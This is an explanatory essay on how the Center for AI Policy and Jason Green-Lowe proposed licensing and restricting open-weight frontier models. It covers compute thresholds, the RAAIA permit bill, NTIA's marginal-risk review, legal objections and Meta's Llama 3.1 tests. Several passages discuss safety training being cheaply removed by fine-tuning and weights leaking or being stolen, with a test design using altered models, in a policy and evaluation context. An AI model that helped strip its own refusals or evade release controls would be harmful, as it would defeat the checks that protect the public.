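# Jason Green-Lowe and the Center for AI Policy on open-weight frontier AI models

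## The first proposal: licences for models above Llama 2, 2023 to early 2024

Jason Green-Lowe is a lawyer who led the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), an advocacy group in Washington that asked Congress to require government permission for the most powerful AI models. According to his CAIP biography, he has more than a decade of experience as a product safety litigator and nonprofit compliance counsellor, holds a law degree from Harvard and teaches a course on AI governance. He was CAIP's legislative director when it opened in 2023 and later its executive director. CAIP wanted the rule to cover models that anyone can download as well as those that developers keep on their own servers, which put it at odds with many people who build, study or use downloadable models.

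Thomas Larsen, a former technical AI safety researcher, ran CAIP at the start. In its launch announcement, *Introducing the Center for AI Policy (& we're hiring!)* (2023), dated 28 August, he wrote that the group wanted to give the US government a "stop button for AI". A new federal authority would monitor computing hardware, license advanced systems and have emergency powers to shut down frontier development. Developers would also face strict liability for extreme harms, so victims would not have to prove fault. Larsen expected that governments would probably need to prevent unsafe AI development for several years. But in *Policy ideas for mitigating AI risk* (2023), an essay of personal opinions from that September, he wrote that he did not advocate a pause "right now", and that a pause would be useful only for putting better governance in place.

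The Center for AI Policy softened the announcement in a later version, from the autumn. It dropped the stop button and spoke of licensing frontier AI so that the government could identify and respond to risks. The core of the plan was still hardware monitoring, licences and strict liability.

### Open weights and training compute

A trained language model is a large file of numbers, called weights or parameters. Whoever has the file can run the model. OpenAI kept the file for GPT-4 to itself and sold access through an online service, so it could filter requests, close accounts or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file. People often call such models open source, although the developer may hold back the training data and code.

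Publishing a model is very hard to undo, because once thousands of people have copies, the developer cannot switch them off or fix a fault in them. Anyone with a copy can also fine-tune it (train it further on new examples) at a small fraction of the original cost. Fine-tuning can make a model better at medical questions, but it can also stop it from refusing dangerous requests. A developer's tests before release therefore do not cover the versions that other people will make from the model.

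Meta published Llama 2 on 18 July 2023, six weeks before CAIP's launch, under a licence that allowed commercial use. CSET (2023), a research centre at Georgetown University, reported Meta's argument that openness would improve security because more people could inspect the model and fix its weaknesses. It saw the release as a sign of a growing divide within the industry. That divide has lasted, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a comparison of developers and jurisdictions, still found no commonly adopted standard for when or how to release advanced models openly.

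A licensing law needs some way to pick out the models it covers. Many proposals use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that training takes. The usual estimate is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Passing one token (a word or a piece of one) through a model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. Peters, writing in the Towards AI newsletter, put Llama 2's training data at 2 trillion tokens. The largest version has 70 billion parameters, so training it took roughly 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12), or 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. The same calculation gives about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP for Falcon 180B, an open-weight model from the United Arab Emirates with 180 billion parameters and 3.5 trillion training tokens.

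CAIP's first definition had a limit on training tokens, which cannot distinguish the smallest Llama 2 from the largest because Meta trained both on the same 2 trillion tokens. A limit on compute can distinguish them, because the smallest model, which has 7 billion parameters, needed only a tenth as much compute as the largest.

### Where CAIP drew the line

CAIP published a definition of "frontier AI" with its launch, and the comments under the announcement soon turned into an argument about it. One commenter read the definition as a set of separate tripwires, any one of which would bring a model under the law. The figures are not all equally secure:

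| Criterion | Figure | Who gave the figure | What CAIP did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test | 70% | A questioner; CAIP's reply accepted it | Said the bar could rise |
| Parameters | 80 or 70 billion | A commenter wrote 80; CAIP's reply mentions a "70B threshold" | Agreed to consider an exception for sparse models |
| Cost of training | $10 million | A commenter, who thought it a reasonable figure | No recorded change |
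| Training data | 1 trillion tokens | Several critics; CAIP's reply defended having such a limit | Deleted the criterion |

The replies on CAIP's behalf appear to be Thomas Larsen's. The writer edited the announcement and deleted a criterion on his own authority, and another participant named "Thomas" among the defenders of regulation. The writer marked some of the replies as personal opinions. Nothing in them suggests that Green-Lowe wrote them, so they are not evidence of his views.

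Larsen chose a threshold of 70% on MMLU because it was just above the 68.9% scored by Llama 2, then the best open model. Measured danger had little to do with the choice. He thought that probably no existing model could cause a catastrophe, but that above Llama 2's level someone could plausibly bootstrap a model into something dangerous. He saw little use in regulating weaker models, because people who couldn't get them would simply use Llama 2. He added that the threshold might rise if better open models came out before a law passed.

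Larsen's second reason was that even if governments agreed to stop AI progress, one remaining route to artificial general intelligence would be to build on the best open model available. He was reluctant to give up the government's power to keep that model from improving. He said he considered it dangerous to open-source models at the current frontier and wanted to prevent "future extensions of the bar".

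Larsen did not object to open models as such, and he wanted to leave existing ones alone, but one purpose of the threshold was to limit the capability of the best open model. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a 2026 blog essay, says that the few AI safety groups whose policies are incompatible with open weights all treat the loss of open weights as collateral damage. That seems too mild a description of CAIP's position in 2023.

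### The argument in the launch thread

The most damaging criticism was that the proposal covered too many models. CAIP had claimed that its proposals would not impede the vast majority of AI developers. Critics answered that Llama, MPT, Falcon, RedPajama, OpenLlama, Qwen and StarCoder had all been trained on at least a trillion tokens, so the definition covered nearly every language model of the previous six months. One critic searched the model-sharing site Hugging Face for "Llama-2" and got 3,276 results. By his reading, each would have to go through government review. He expected the problem to grow because small open models are cheap to run and developers improve them by training them on more and more text. A token limit would therefore cover the models that hobbyists use most.

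Larsen removed the data criterion and promised to exempt open models that were already out, agreeing that putting them "back in the box" was intractable. He also revised the claim about developers, writing that the law would currently regulate only a few labs "and people working with their models". He explained that most AI development concerns things like image classifiers, weather forecasting and self-driving cars. The critics were not much happier. One argued that "people working with their models" was a very large group, since the most popular Llama 2 weights alone had over 500,000 downloads, and about 2,000 of the 15,000 preprints posted that year in one AI category appeared to concern language models.

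Deleting the token limit did not settle the matter either. Llama 2 itself fell below the MMLU line, but one commenter said dozens of fine-tuned versions already scored above 70% and called them "laughably far from threats". The exemption would protect existing versions, but it is much less clear what would happen to a new one, which a student might make in an afternoon from exempt weights. Larsen's answer was to offer a fast-track exemption for models that met the definition but were clearly not dangerous. He also planned a system of tiers, in which lower-tier models would have to be reported to the government but would not need a licence. He said the wide definition covered the models the authority would have legal power over, and the authority would not restrict all of them.

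That distinction makes sense in law, but it doesn't solve the administrative problem. One critic argued that an agency with thousands of harmless models to approve would either examine each one and become hated, or turn into a rubber stamp. The critic thought both might happen, and gave the Food and Drug Administration as an example. Another participant, gallabytes, worried that regulators would prescribe safety techniques that were years out of date, and that if the field depended on approved techniques, the rules could make a catastrophe more likely.

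Several people said that nobody could enforce such a law. Enforcing a licence requirement for fine-tuning a file already on thousands of private computers would require surveillance of those computers. One commenter predicted that OpenAI would treat fines as a running cost while independent developers stopped work and waited for permission. People also disagreed about whether the plan was constitutional. A defender compared it with drug and weapons regulation, which Congress may pass under its power over commerce, and an opponent replied that this power does not permit prior restraint on speech. One critic who expected language and image models to become an ordinary means of expression called the proposed powers censorship.

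The two sides agreed on little about the danger itself. One critic had never read an account of a language model taking over that made sense to him. Another noted that the threshold of 70% on MMLU was about the level of ChatGPT 3.5, which was very far from posing a risk of catastrophe. Larsen replied that he had deliberately set the threshold well below the point of catastrophic risk, because nobody can predict exactly what a model will be able to do before it is trained. Another participant thought it quite plausible, at perhaps 5%, that a model with a thousand times the training compute of GPT-3.5 would pose such a risk. A precautionary threshold looks sensible if one accepts an estimate like that, but otherwise CAIP was proposing to license thousands of harmless programs.

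A fixed compute threshold also becomes less safe as algorithms improve. A commenter who shared some of CAIP's worries assumed that 10^27 FLOP is a dangerous amount of training at 2023 levels of efficiency, and that algorithms become twice as efficient every year. After ten years they would be about a thousand times as efficient, so 10^24 FLOP would be just as dangerous. The threshold must therefore fall to stay safe, while cheaper hardware brings more developers up to it. The commenter thought CAIP should admit that its proposal would probably affect most people working with generative AI within five to ten years. Others wanted a threshold that rose with the field, such as a percentage of the best current performance. A relative threshold keeps the law confined to a handful of leading labs, but it stops covering each generation of models once a better one appears, even if the older models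 are dangerous.

Participants also argued about CAIP's competence. One of them, Zach, suspected that the group had not thought much about its criteria and had made an honest mistake about their reach. Nora, apparently the Nora Belrose whose post on X had drawn a parallel discussion there, replied that this was damning in a different way, since thinking carefully about proposals was the organisation's whole job. Another commenter gave CAIP credit for publishing concrete numbers and changing one in response to criticism. Both Nora's criticism and this credit seem fair.

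The federal government set its own threshold two months after the launch, in President Biden's executive order of October 2023. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* sets out the order's definition of a "dual-use foundation model", which includes a size of at least tens of billions of parameters. That minimum is no higher than CAIP's, but a model had to meet all of the order's conditions to be covered, whereas crossing any one of CAIP's thresholds was enough.

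### The concentration of power

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and teacher, had already made a broader case against licensing in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023), a response to a white paper called *Frontier AI Regulation* and the European Parliament's draft of the AI Act. He published it on 10 July, seven weeks before CAIP existed, so he could not have been responding to CAIP's thresholds, but his reasoning also applies to them.

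Howard argues that a general-purpose model is like a computer or a pen in that nobody can guarantee it will never do harm. A regulator who insists on safety must therefore keep the public away from the model itself and let them use only a restricted service built on it. People inside the company can still fine-tune the full model, study its internal workings and use it to build the next one, so their lead grows. Everyone else who wants power then has a strong motive to steal the weights, bribe someone for them, or spend the roughly $100 million that Howard thought it would take to train a rival. The licensing board decides who may build the most powerful technology in the world, and the companies it regulates have every reason to capture the board.

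Howard would regulate uses instead, with rules for high-risk applications, disclosure when someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure, and liability for those who do harm. He later argued in *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024) that rules on release spare the big closed companies, because they seldom release their strongest models and make their money by offering them as a service.

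Part of Howard's criticism does not apply to CAIP's plan, which covered development, so OpenAI would have needed a licence as well as Meta, and which included strict liability from the beginning. His principle that toolmakers are not responsible for what others do with their tools is also less firm than he suggests, because product liability law, Green-Lowe's former field, holds manufacturers responsible for defective designs. Howard's claim that weights leak too easily for anyone to control is also in tension with his claim that control will leave them in a few hands. He could reply that they would leak mainly to the rich and the unscrupulous. That would still be worrying, but licensing would then not produce a stable monopoly.

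The central point still holds despite these objections. A closed company with a licence could go on selling access to a model well above 70% on MMLU, while a developer that existed to publish its weights would have no comparable alternative if the authority refused. Larsen wanted the government to be able to stop open models from advancing beyond the best one already released, which would almost necessarily give closed companies a lead. He did not address this in his replies in the launch thread. The disadvantage to open developers might be justified if open frontier models really are as dangerous as he feared, but CAIP needed to make that case, and in 2023 it mostly argued that the law would affect few developers.

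### The revised thresholds

By the end of 2023, CAIP was drafting a model bill and had met with more than fifty congressional staffers. In January 2024 the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn, who had opposed the plan in the launch thread, listed CAIP among the AI safety groups whose proposals would have banned existing open models or capped future ones near the current level. 1a3orn reported that in a recent interview CAIP had described its approach as a scalpel and had classed models trained with more than 3 × 10^24 FLOP or scoring above 85% on MMLU as "high risk", which meant developers could not release them openly.

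1a3orn attributed these figures to CAIP without naming a speaker. The interview was probably *The Center for AI Policy talks government regulation*, a December 2023 episode of the podcast The Bayesian Conspiracy with Green-Lowe and his colleague Jakub Kraus, since the date and subject fit. It is uncertain which of them gave the numbers, or in what words, so the figures are best treated as a secondhand account of CAIP's position.

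If 1a3orn reported them correctly, CAIP's proposals had changed a lot in four months. The new compute threshold was about three and a half times what Llama 2 had needed, enough to train a 70-billion-parameter model on some 7 trillion tokens. Falcon 180B was slightly over it. 1a3orn wrote that the rule would have outlawed Falcon, but doubted that an American law would have mattered to a developer in the Emirates. Larsen's promise to exempt existing models would presumably have covered Falcon anyway. The test-score threshold had moved from just above Llama 2 to just below GPT-4, which 1a3orn put at about 90%. 1a3orn's main charge was therefore that CAIP was trying to hold open models permanently below GPT-4. "Permanently" goes further than the evidence, since Larsen had been willing to raise the threshold as open models improved. But the rule for models over the threshold had become stricter.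 In August such a model needed a licence, with a fast track for harmless ones, and now, by 1a3orn's account, it could not be open at all.

The same list included the Center for AI Safety, a separate organisation with a similar name. It had suggested to a federal agency a threshold of 10^23 FLOP, 80 billion parameters or 70% on MMLU. Critics who attribute the 10^23 figure to Green-Lowe's group are confusing the two organisations. The figure was one-thirtieth of the compute threshold that 1a3orn reported for CAIP, and one-eighth of the compute used to train the largest Llama 2 model.

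## The permit bill and the advice to federal regulators, spring 2024

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 also told the Commerce Department to study models with widely available weights. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked for public comments in February 2024 and received 332. CAIP published a summary of its own comment, *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024), on 29 March. It recommended that the government find better ways to monitor AI and forecast when highly capable systems might arrive, and that it prevent the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available. The summary has no named author, so it shows CAIP's position but not Green-Lowe's own words, although he was executive director by early April.

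The recommendations depend on each other. Because a release cannot be undone, a rule against releasing high-risk models works only if the government can recognise such a model beforehand. The rule also depends heavily on what counts as high-risk, and CAIP had already drafted a definition. On 11 March it posted a model bill, *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024), which it linked to one part of a 284-page plan by Gladstone AI, a firm that had consulted government offices, nonprofits and AI labs. CAIP formally launched the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act (RAAIA) on 9 April. In the Center for AI Policy's *Release* (2024), Green-Lowe said that private companies lack the right incentives to deal fully with the risk, and that the government must be ready to intervene rapidly in an emergency. The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2024) offered the text to congressional offices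 to use in whole or in part, but nobody introduced it.

### The marginal-risk argument

Two days before CAIP's summary appeared, 21 researchers sent NTIA their own comment, published by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2024). They wanted the government to look at marginal risk, the risk that an open model adds beyond that already posed by closed models and older tools such as search engines. If a search engine gives a would-be attacker the same help as an open model, keeping the model private does not make anyone safer.

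The method came from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. Assessors specify who might do what harm, describe existing attacks and defences, and look for evidence of what the open model adds. They then consider how well society could adapt and state the remaining uncertainties. The researchers used this method to examine studies of seven kinds of misuse: targeted phishing, cyberattacks, disinformation, bioweapons, voice cloning, non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material. They found a complete analysis only for the last, and it showed a real added risk. Their own preliminary work also found a considerable added risk for intimate images, but a low one for automated detection of software vulnerabilities, partly because defenders can use the same tools.

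This does not prove that open models are safe. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that research on threats such as cyberattacks and bioweapons was insufficient to characterise the marginal risk, so that risk may be large or small. The researchers advised NTIA that substantive requirements for developers should wait for substantial evidence. Several of them had already warned that CAIP's preferred tools, licensing and liability for downstream harm, would probably do disproportionate damage to open developers (Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues, *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, 2023).

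The argument also overlooks how small increases in risk can add up, however good the studies are. Suppose each of ten successive open models is slightly more useful to an attacker than the one before. A regulator who compares each model only with its predecessor will approve all ten, even if the tenth is far more dangerous than anything that existed before the first.

NTIA published its conclusions on 30 July in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). It adopted the marginal-risk approach and counted a risk as marginal only if it was greater for open models than for closed ones, greater than the risk from other technologies, and greater than the risk from open models already in circulation. Under the last condition, successive models could each add only a little risk while the total grew large. However, NTIA added that the existence of equally unsafe systems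 does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model.

From the evidence available in mid-2024, NTIA could not conclude that restrictions on open weights were warranted, or rule out that they would be later. It found that no current model, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than the internet did. It therefore advised the government to collect evidence, develop thresholds and be ready to restrict access if the risks grew. NTIA's fact sheet (2024) said the government should refrain from restricting open weights for currently available systems, and NTIA's press release (2024) said it should refrain from "immediately" restricting open weights for the largest systems.

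This plan had much in common with CAIP's request for monitoring and forecasting. NTIA also conceded that a release cannot feasibly be reversed and that evidence of danger might appear only after developers had released the dangerous models, the two facts on which CAIP's case for restriction mainly rests. They disagreed mainly about what to do in the meantime. NTIA would let developers publish until the government had evidence of danger, while a permit law would require developers to produce evidence of safety first. NTIA gave practical reasons for its choice in *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, noting that restrictions could slow safety research and push investment abroad, and that the risks would persist if other countries did not adopt similar rules.

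The evidence has been slow to arrive. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026), most evaluations still do not compare models systematically with existing tools and proprietary models. It adds that even a good comparison on release day cannot establish how much harm will follow, because later fine-tuning can weaken a model's protections. This is a reason for caution, but it also makes it harder for a developer to show that a release is safe.

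### What the bill would have required

This account of RAAIA's provisions relies on the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's section-by-section reading of the bill in *RTFB*. The bill would have created a new agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, and sorted AI systems into tiers. Systems trained with less than 10^24 FLOP would initially be classed as "low-concern" and face no restrictions.

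A system would become "medium-concern" at 10^24 FLOP. Its developer would have to register a training plan in advance, giving the maximum compute, purpose and location, and then test the system every month. If the system scored 80% on any benchmark listed in the bill, it would become "high-concern" and need permits, so the developer would have to stop training and report it. The high-concern tier covered systems with at least one capability that could pose a major security risk, and systems at or very near the frontier, on the ground that nobody yet fully understood the threats they posed. The agency would have a year to define a higher tier.

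The largest Llama 2 model, at about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, would have been just under the compute line. The number of training tokens that takes a 70-billion-parameter model over it is:

10^24 ÷ (6 × 70 × 10^9) ≈ 2.4 × 10^12

That is 2.4 trillion tokens, only a fifth more than Llama 2 was trained on. Mowshowitz thought the threshold was too low. But models above it only had to be registered and tested, whereas CAIP's first proposal of 2023 required a licence for models over its threshold. The bill also had a clause protecting existing systems, in keeping with Larsen's promise to leave models already in circulation alone.

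High-concern systems would need separate permits for hardware, training, possession of weights and deployment. Each permit would apply to a particular system, and a substantial change would require a new application. Panels of three randomly chosen officials, whom the bill called AI Judges, would score applications within 60 days. The agency would update the scoring criteria at least once a year. The panels could consider the applicant's resources and reputation, and the agency could require outside audits and insurance. An established company could meet these requirements much more easily than a volunteer project could.

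Open-source applicants would pay no application fee. The bill did not set the fee, and Mowshowitz said that any fee large enough to matter would be outrageous. The exemption was therefore probably worth little compared with the cost of audits, insurance and a safety plan.

The liability rules were more serious for open developers. The bill imposed strict liability, with an exception for bona fide error, and joint and several liability, which lets a victim collect all the damages from any one responsible party. It stated that open-source release was no defence. If a stranger fine-tuned a model to remove its refusals and used it in an attack, the victim would have good reason to sue the developer, because the stranger might have no money. The threat of a lawsuit gives developers a reason to consider foreseeable misuse before publishing. But the Stanford comment had warned that exposure to a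 risk developers cannot easily control could discourage open releases altogether, and RAAIA did little to meet that concern.

The bill was also poorly matched to the best-documented harms. NTIA noted that people make abusive sexual images using open models with far fewer than ten billion parameters, and RAAIA listed image generators among the systems that should qualify for a fast-track form of less than two pages. This was consistent with CAIP's focus on catastrophes, but the bill put its heaviest duties where the evidence of marginal risk was weakest.

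### Scoring an open-weight release

Section 8(k) required the agency to consider the risks and benefits of open-source frontier systems fairly, including the difficulty of taking a dangerous open system off the market and the value of collaborative, transparent development. It also ruled out automatic determinations. Mowshowitz thought this promise meaningless. By his count, an open-weight model would fail five of the eight considerations for a deployment permit, and he concluded that a high-concern model with open weights "must be illegal, period".

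Readers can check the count with a hypothetical case. A research consortium trains a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, which takes about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. In a monthly test during the run, the model scores 82% on a listed benchmark, so the consortium stops training, obtains hardware and training permits, and then finishes the run. It has trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, paid for an outside audit and written a licence that forbids harmful uses. It now wants to publish the weights.

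| Deployment criterion | What the consortium could offer | Likely score |
|---|---|---|
| Robust alignment under plausible conditions | Good results for the published version, but users can remove its refusals | Low |
| Traceability | Names of the first downloaders, but not of people who get copies from them | Low |
| No access in places without adequate AI safety laws | Nothing effective once people share the file | None |
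| No later changes that increase the risk | Licence terms that are hard to enforce | Close to none |
| Monitoring and shutdown | Requests to data centres to stop running it | Low |
| Danger that it could advance AI capabilities | Test results | Depends on the model |
| Danger that it could survive or spread on its own | Test results | Depends on the model |
| Direct catastrophic risks, such as bioweapons | Test results | Depends on the model |

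The count is fairly accurate. The consortium might earn some credit for shutdown, because at two bytes per parameter the 400-gigabyte file would be too large for an ordinary personal computer. Many users would therefore have to rent servers, and NTIA considered the need for commercial data centres relevant to whether takedown requests would work. But if the agency weighted all eight criteria equally, the open release could earn three full marks and partial marks on a few others, while a closed competitor could in principle earn all eight.

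Mowshowitz's conclusion is too sweeping, though. He did not see how a high-concern system could be fit for open release. His doubt is persuasive for a model with a demonstrated dangerous capability, which would also do badly on the last three criteria. But a model could instead enter the high-concern tier by passing a benchmark or being near the frontier. If tests showed that the consortium's model gave little help with weapons and could not operate on its own, a panel might reasonably decide that control after release mattered less. Section 8(k)'s promise of fair consideration, though narrow, would then prevent the panel from refusing a permit merely because the weights were open, and would give the consortium grounds for an appeal.

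The permit for possessing weights looks like a bigger obstacle than the deployment score. Its criteria included knowing customers' real identities and limiting access to people with the proper permits. Using or improving a frontier model without a permit would be a misdemeanour, punishable by six months to a year in jail. Taken literally, these terms would require a permit for everyone who downloaded the consortium's model, and another for anyone who fine-tuned it substantially. Unless the agency found a way to license the public at large, the consortium could publish its weights only to people the government had already approved, which is not open release in the usual sense.

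### Chilson's charge and Green-Lowe's reply

Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, attacked the bill in Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI*. He wrote that open-source projects would have to verify and track the identities of all their users and make sure each had a "legitimate, pro-social interest". He also objected that the agency would regulate systems as harmless as weather forecasting, and that its head could shut down the whole frontier industry for six months without asking anyone.

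Green-Lowe replied in a signed letter to the editor. He denied that RAAIA would force "all open-source AI projects" to track their users. He wrote that open-source efforts would be exempt from application fees and that regulators would have to apply the safety rules fairly, without disadvantaging open approaches. He also wrote that the bill explicitly exempted weather models and that the emergency powers would lapse after two months without presidential approval.

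Green-Lowe was right that most open projects would have had no such duty, since the bill placed no restrictions on low-concern systems, a point Chilson left out. But Chilson had written about "all users", not all projects, and for high-concern systems his charge had a basis in the bill. The permit criteria included customers' real identities and a plan for traceability. "Must" was too strong, because these were factors in a score rather than absolute duties, but an applicant who ignored them would lose points. Mowshowitz described the rest of section 8(k) as, in effect, a test of whether a system might be acceptable if it were not really open source. Chilson's phrase about a pro-social interest may well come from that part of the bill.

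A fee exemption does not address a complaint about tracking. The fairness requirement is more relevant, but Green-Lowe did not explain how a developer could publish weights to everyone and still satisfy criteria about knowing who has them. He was right in substance about weather models, although by Mowshowitz's account the bill gave them a fast track with a short form rather than a full exemption. Although Mowshowitz agreed with most of the bill's core ideas and Chilson thought it authoritarian, both saw it as incompatible with ordinary open release of the most advanced models. Green-Lowe would have had a stronger reply if he had accepted this and defended it as a necessary tradeoff for controlling the most dangerous models.

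### Permits as prior restraint

Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the bill an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint". Prior restraints are government orders or licensing rules that stop speech before it happens, and American courts are very suspicious of them. The objection applies only if publishing weights is a form of speech. Chilson and Whitehair (2024), in *Public Interest Comment on the National Telecommunications and Information Administration*, argued that it is. They compared weights with object code, the form of a program that a machine runs, and said that people who want to publish weights have a protected interest in doing so. NTIA cited similar comments from other groups, along with a contrary article by the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein.

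In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) reached the opposite conclusion. Both work at organisations concerned with AI risk and favour restricting dangerous models, but they considered the legal obstacles in detail. They relied partly on *Bernstein*, a 1990s case about encryption software. On their reading, the courts protected source code, which researchers write and discuss, but the appeals court declined to extend that protection to object code. Nobody discusses a model's billions of parameters one by one, so Mark and Scher thought courts would probably treat weights as instructions to a machine. If they are right, the comparison with object code weakens Chilson's case. However, *Bernstein* is not a binding precedent, and the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether software is speech.

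Even if weights are speech, a permit system could be constitutional. Mark and Scher distinguish a ban on publication, which courts presume to be unconstitutional, from a licensing scheme, which can be lawful if it has clear standards, prompt decisions and access to the courts, and if the government must justify any refusal. A court would also ask how strong the government's reason was. Because testing for bioweapons instructions involves examining what a model writes, a court might call the rule content-based and require it to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. To show such an interest, Mark and Scher cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court allowed the government to ban training two terrorist groups in peaceful conflict resolution, without proof that either planned an imminent attack on the United States. They think the argument would work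 for biological weapons but that some courts might find the loss of control over AI too abstract.

They also conclude that no existing agency has the power to restrict open weights, and that Congress would have to grant that power clearly. RAAIA included such a grant, stating that Congress intended to delegate the authority to reduce major security risks by every method in the bill.

RAAIA did less well on the safeguards for licensing schemes. Applicants could appeal to a board and then to the courts, and the 60-day limit was reasonably prompt, although the drafters allowed for the agency lacking the capacity to meet it. The standards were much vaguer. The bill left most of the scoring to the agency, and Mowshowitz worried that officials could use their discretion to favour insiders or punish people they disliked. The burden of proof also lay mostly on the developer. A court could overturn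 stricter criteria only if the agency had exceeded its authority, or on clear and convincing evidence that overturning them would pose no major security risk.

"Abjectly unconstitutional" therefore seems too strong a description of permits in general, but RAAIA as drafted was vulnerable to a constitutional challenge. Congress could fix the vague standards by writing the main criteria into the law. The burden of proof would be harder to fix, because CAIP wanted developers to show that a model was safe before releasing it, while a court that treated weights as speech would expect the government to show that the model was dangerous.

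## Llama 3.1 and California's SB 1047, summer 2024

Meta released Llama 3.1 on 23 July 2024, a week before NTIA published its conclusions. The largest version has 405 billion parameters, and Meta called it the first frontier-level open-source model. *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*, a journalist's analysis published in Understanding AI that week, judged it slightly weaker than the best models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, but by far the most powerful open-weight model yet released.

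The Center for AI Policy responded with an unsigned statement. Meta had used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train the model, about 45 times as much as for the largest Llama 2. CAIP said that RAAIA would have required advance registration and basic benchmark testing for this training run, but not a full licence application, which it said would be required starting at 10^26 FLOP.

CAIP may have understated what its own bill would have done. A model nearly as capable as the best closed ones could easily have scored 80% on a listed benchmark or counted as near the frontier, and either would have put it in the high-concern tier. The "basic" tests might therefore have led directly to the permit process.

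CAIP's other complaints had little to do with catastrophe. Meta had said only that its training data came from "a variety of data sources", which fell short of the Open Source Initiative's draft standard for open-source AI. CAIP cited Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who had criticised the restrictions in Meta's licence and the apparent lack of tests for racial and gender bias. It also worried about the strain of training runs on the power grid.

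### Testing a model that anyone can change

CAIP's main complaint was that Meta had "essentially run a closed-source safety test on an open-source AI system". CAIP credited Meta with voluntarily testing whether the model would make catastrophic risks worse. But as far as CAIP could tell from Meta's technical report, Meta had tested only the version fine-tuned to avoid dangerous behaviour. CAIP noted that researchers had removed such training from a Llama 2 model for only $200. It saw no evidence that Meta had checked whether Llama 3.1 could help someone develop biological weapons once its safety training was removed.

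The reasoning is sound. Customers of a hosted model cannot change it, so its refusals are part of what an attacker has to get past. With an open-weight model, refusals only stop people who don't bother to remove them, so a test that records refusals is weak evidence of the model's knowledge or capabilities.

Meta's report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), partly supports CAIP's position. In one test, Meta gave the models prompts designed to make them run malicious code, and the 405-billion-parameter version complied 10.4% of the time. That figure depends on how often the model refuses as well as what it can do, so it would probably be higher for an altered copy. Meta also ran two studies of uplift, the extra success people have when a model helps them. In the cyberattack study, novices and experts first attempted a hacking challenge with only the internet, then one of similar difficulty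 with the internet and Llama 3.1. The other study examined whether the model could help people plan chemical or biological attacks.

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), Meta's companion report on cybersecurity, found that the model did not appear to make cyberattacks significantly more successful than the open web did. This is useful evidence of low marginal risk, and it is a little stronger because participants used the model on the second of two challenges, when practice on the first should already have helped them. It is harder to tell whether the participants in either study used a version that still refused requests. CAIP's "as far as we can tell" expressed about the right level of confidence.

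Meta's advice on misuse also fits CAIP's criticism. Meta recommended that cloud companies hosting the model run Llama Guard 3, a separate program that can detect and block requests for help with cyberattacks. Someone running the model on their own machines could leave the program out.

A test that met CAIP's objection would measure:

added risk = success rate with the internet and an altered model − success rate with the internet alone

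Evaluators would alter the model as a capable attacker might, by removing its refusals and perhaps training it further in the relevant field. Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of participants succeed with the internet alone, 21% with the published model and 30% with the altered one. Testing only the published model would show an added risk of one percentage point, when the release adds ten. Even the result for the altered model would be provisional, since people may find better ways to improve the model after its release.

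OpenAI has since run a test of this kind. Before publishing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it fine-tuned the larger one to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and found that even this version stayed below OpenAI's threshold for high capability. So the test is practical, at least for a company with OpenAI's resources.

### Zuckerberg's case for openness

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published an essay defending open models on the day of the release. Time reported his arguments along with replies from two AI safety advocates. Zuckerberg argued that open models are safer with respect to accidental harm because more people can examine and improve them, as has happened with open-source software. On deliberate misuse, he argued that if everyone has models of similar quality, governments and large institutions can use their greater computing power to check bad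 actors.

The comparison with software is limited. Nobody can read 405 billion parameters the way programmers read source code. A software repair reaches most users through an update, but Meta cannot make people replace the copies of the model they already have. Outside researchers do learn things from open weights that they could not learn through a company's online service, but any faults they find remain in those copies.

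Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, replied that not all large actors are benevolent, and that authoritarian states would probably use models like Llama to stay in power. He added that countries with weak institutions and few resources are much more exposed to AI-powered attacks. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group Control AI, said that an attacker needs to get lucky only once, while defenders must succeed every time. He said that a virus can spread in days, but a treatment can take years to deploy.

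Zuckerberg's argument depends largely on whether computing power provides protection. In cybersecurity it often does, because a large company can search its own software for weaknesses before attackers find them. It helps much less against a biological attack, because vaccines and hospitals take time to prepare however good the models are. His argument is therefore weakest on biological attacks, the danger that CAIP had accused Meta of failing to test for.

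Zuckerberg also argued that closing American models would not keep them from China, since most technology companies could not prevent the theft of their weights. He said startups, universities and small businesses would miss out instead. Miotti answered that Zuckerberg's solution to theft was "to just give it to them for free". Even if Zuckerberg was right about China, his argument does not apply to terrorists, who are much less able than a state to steal weights from Meta.

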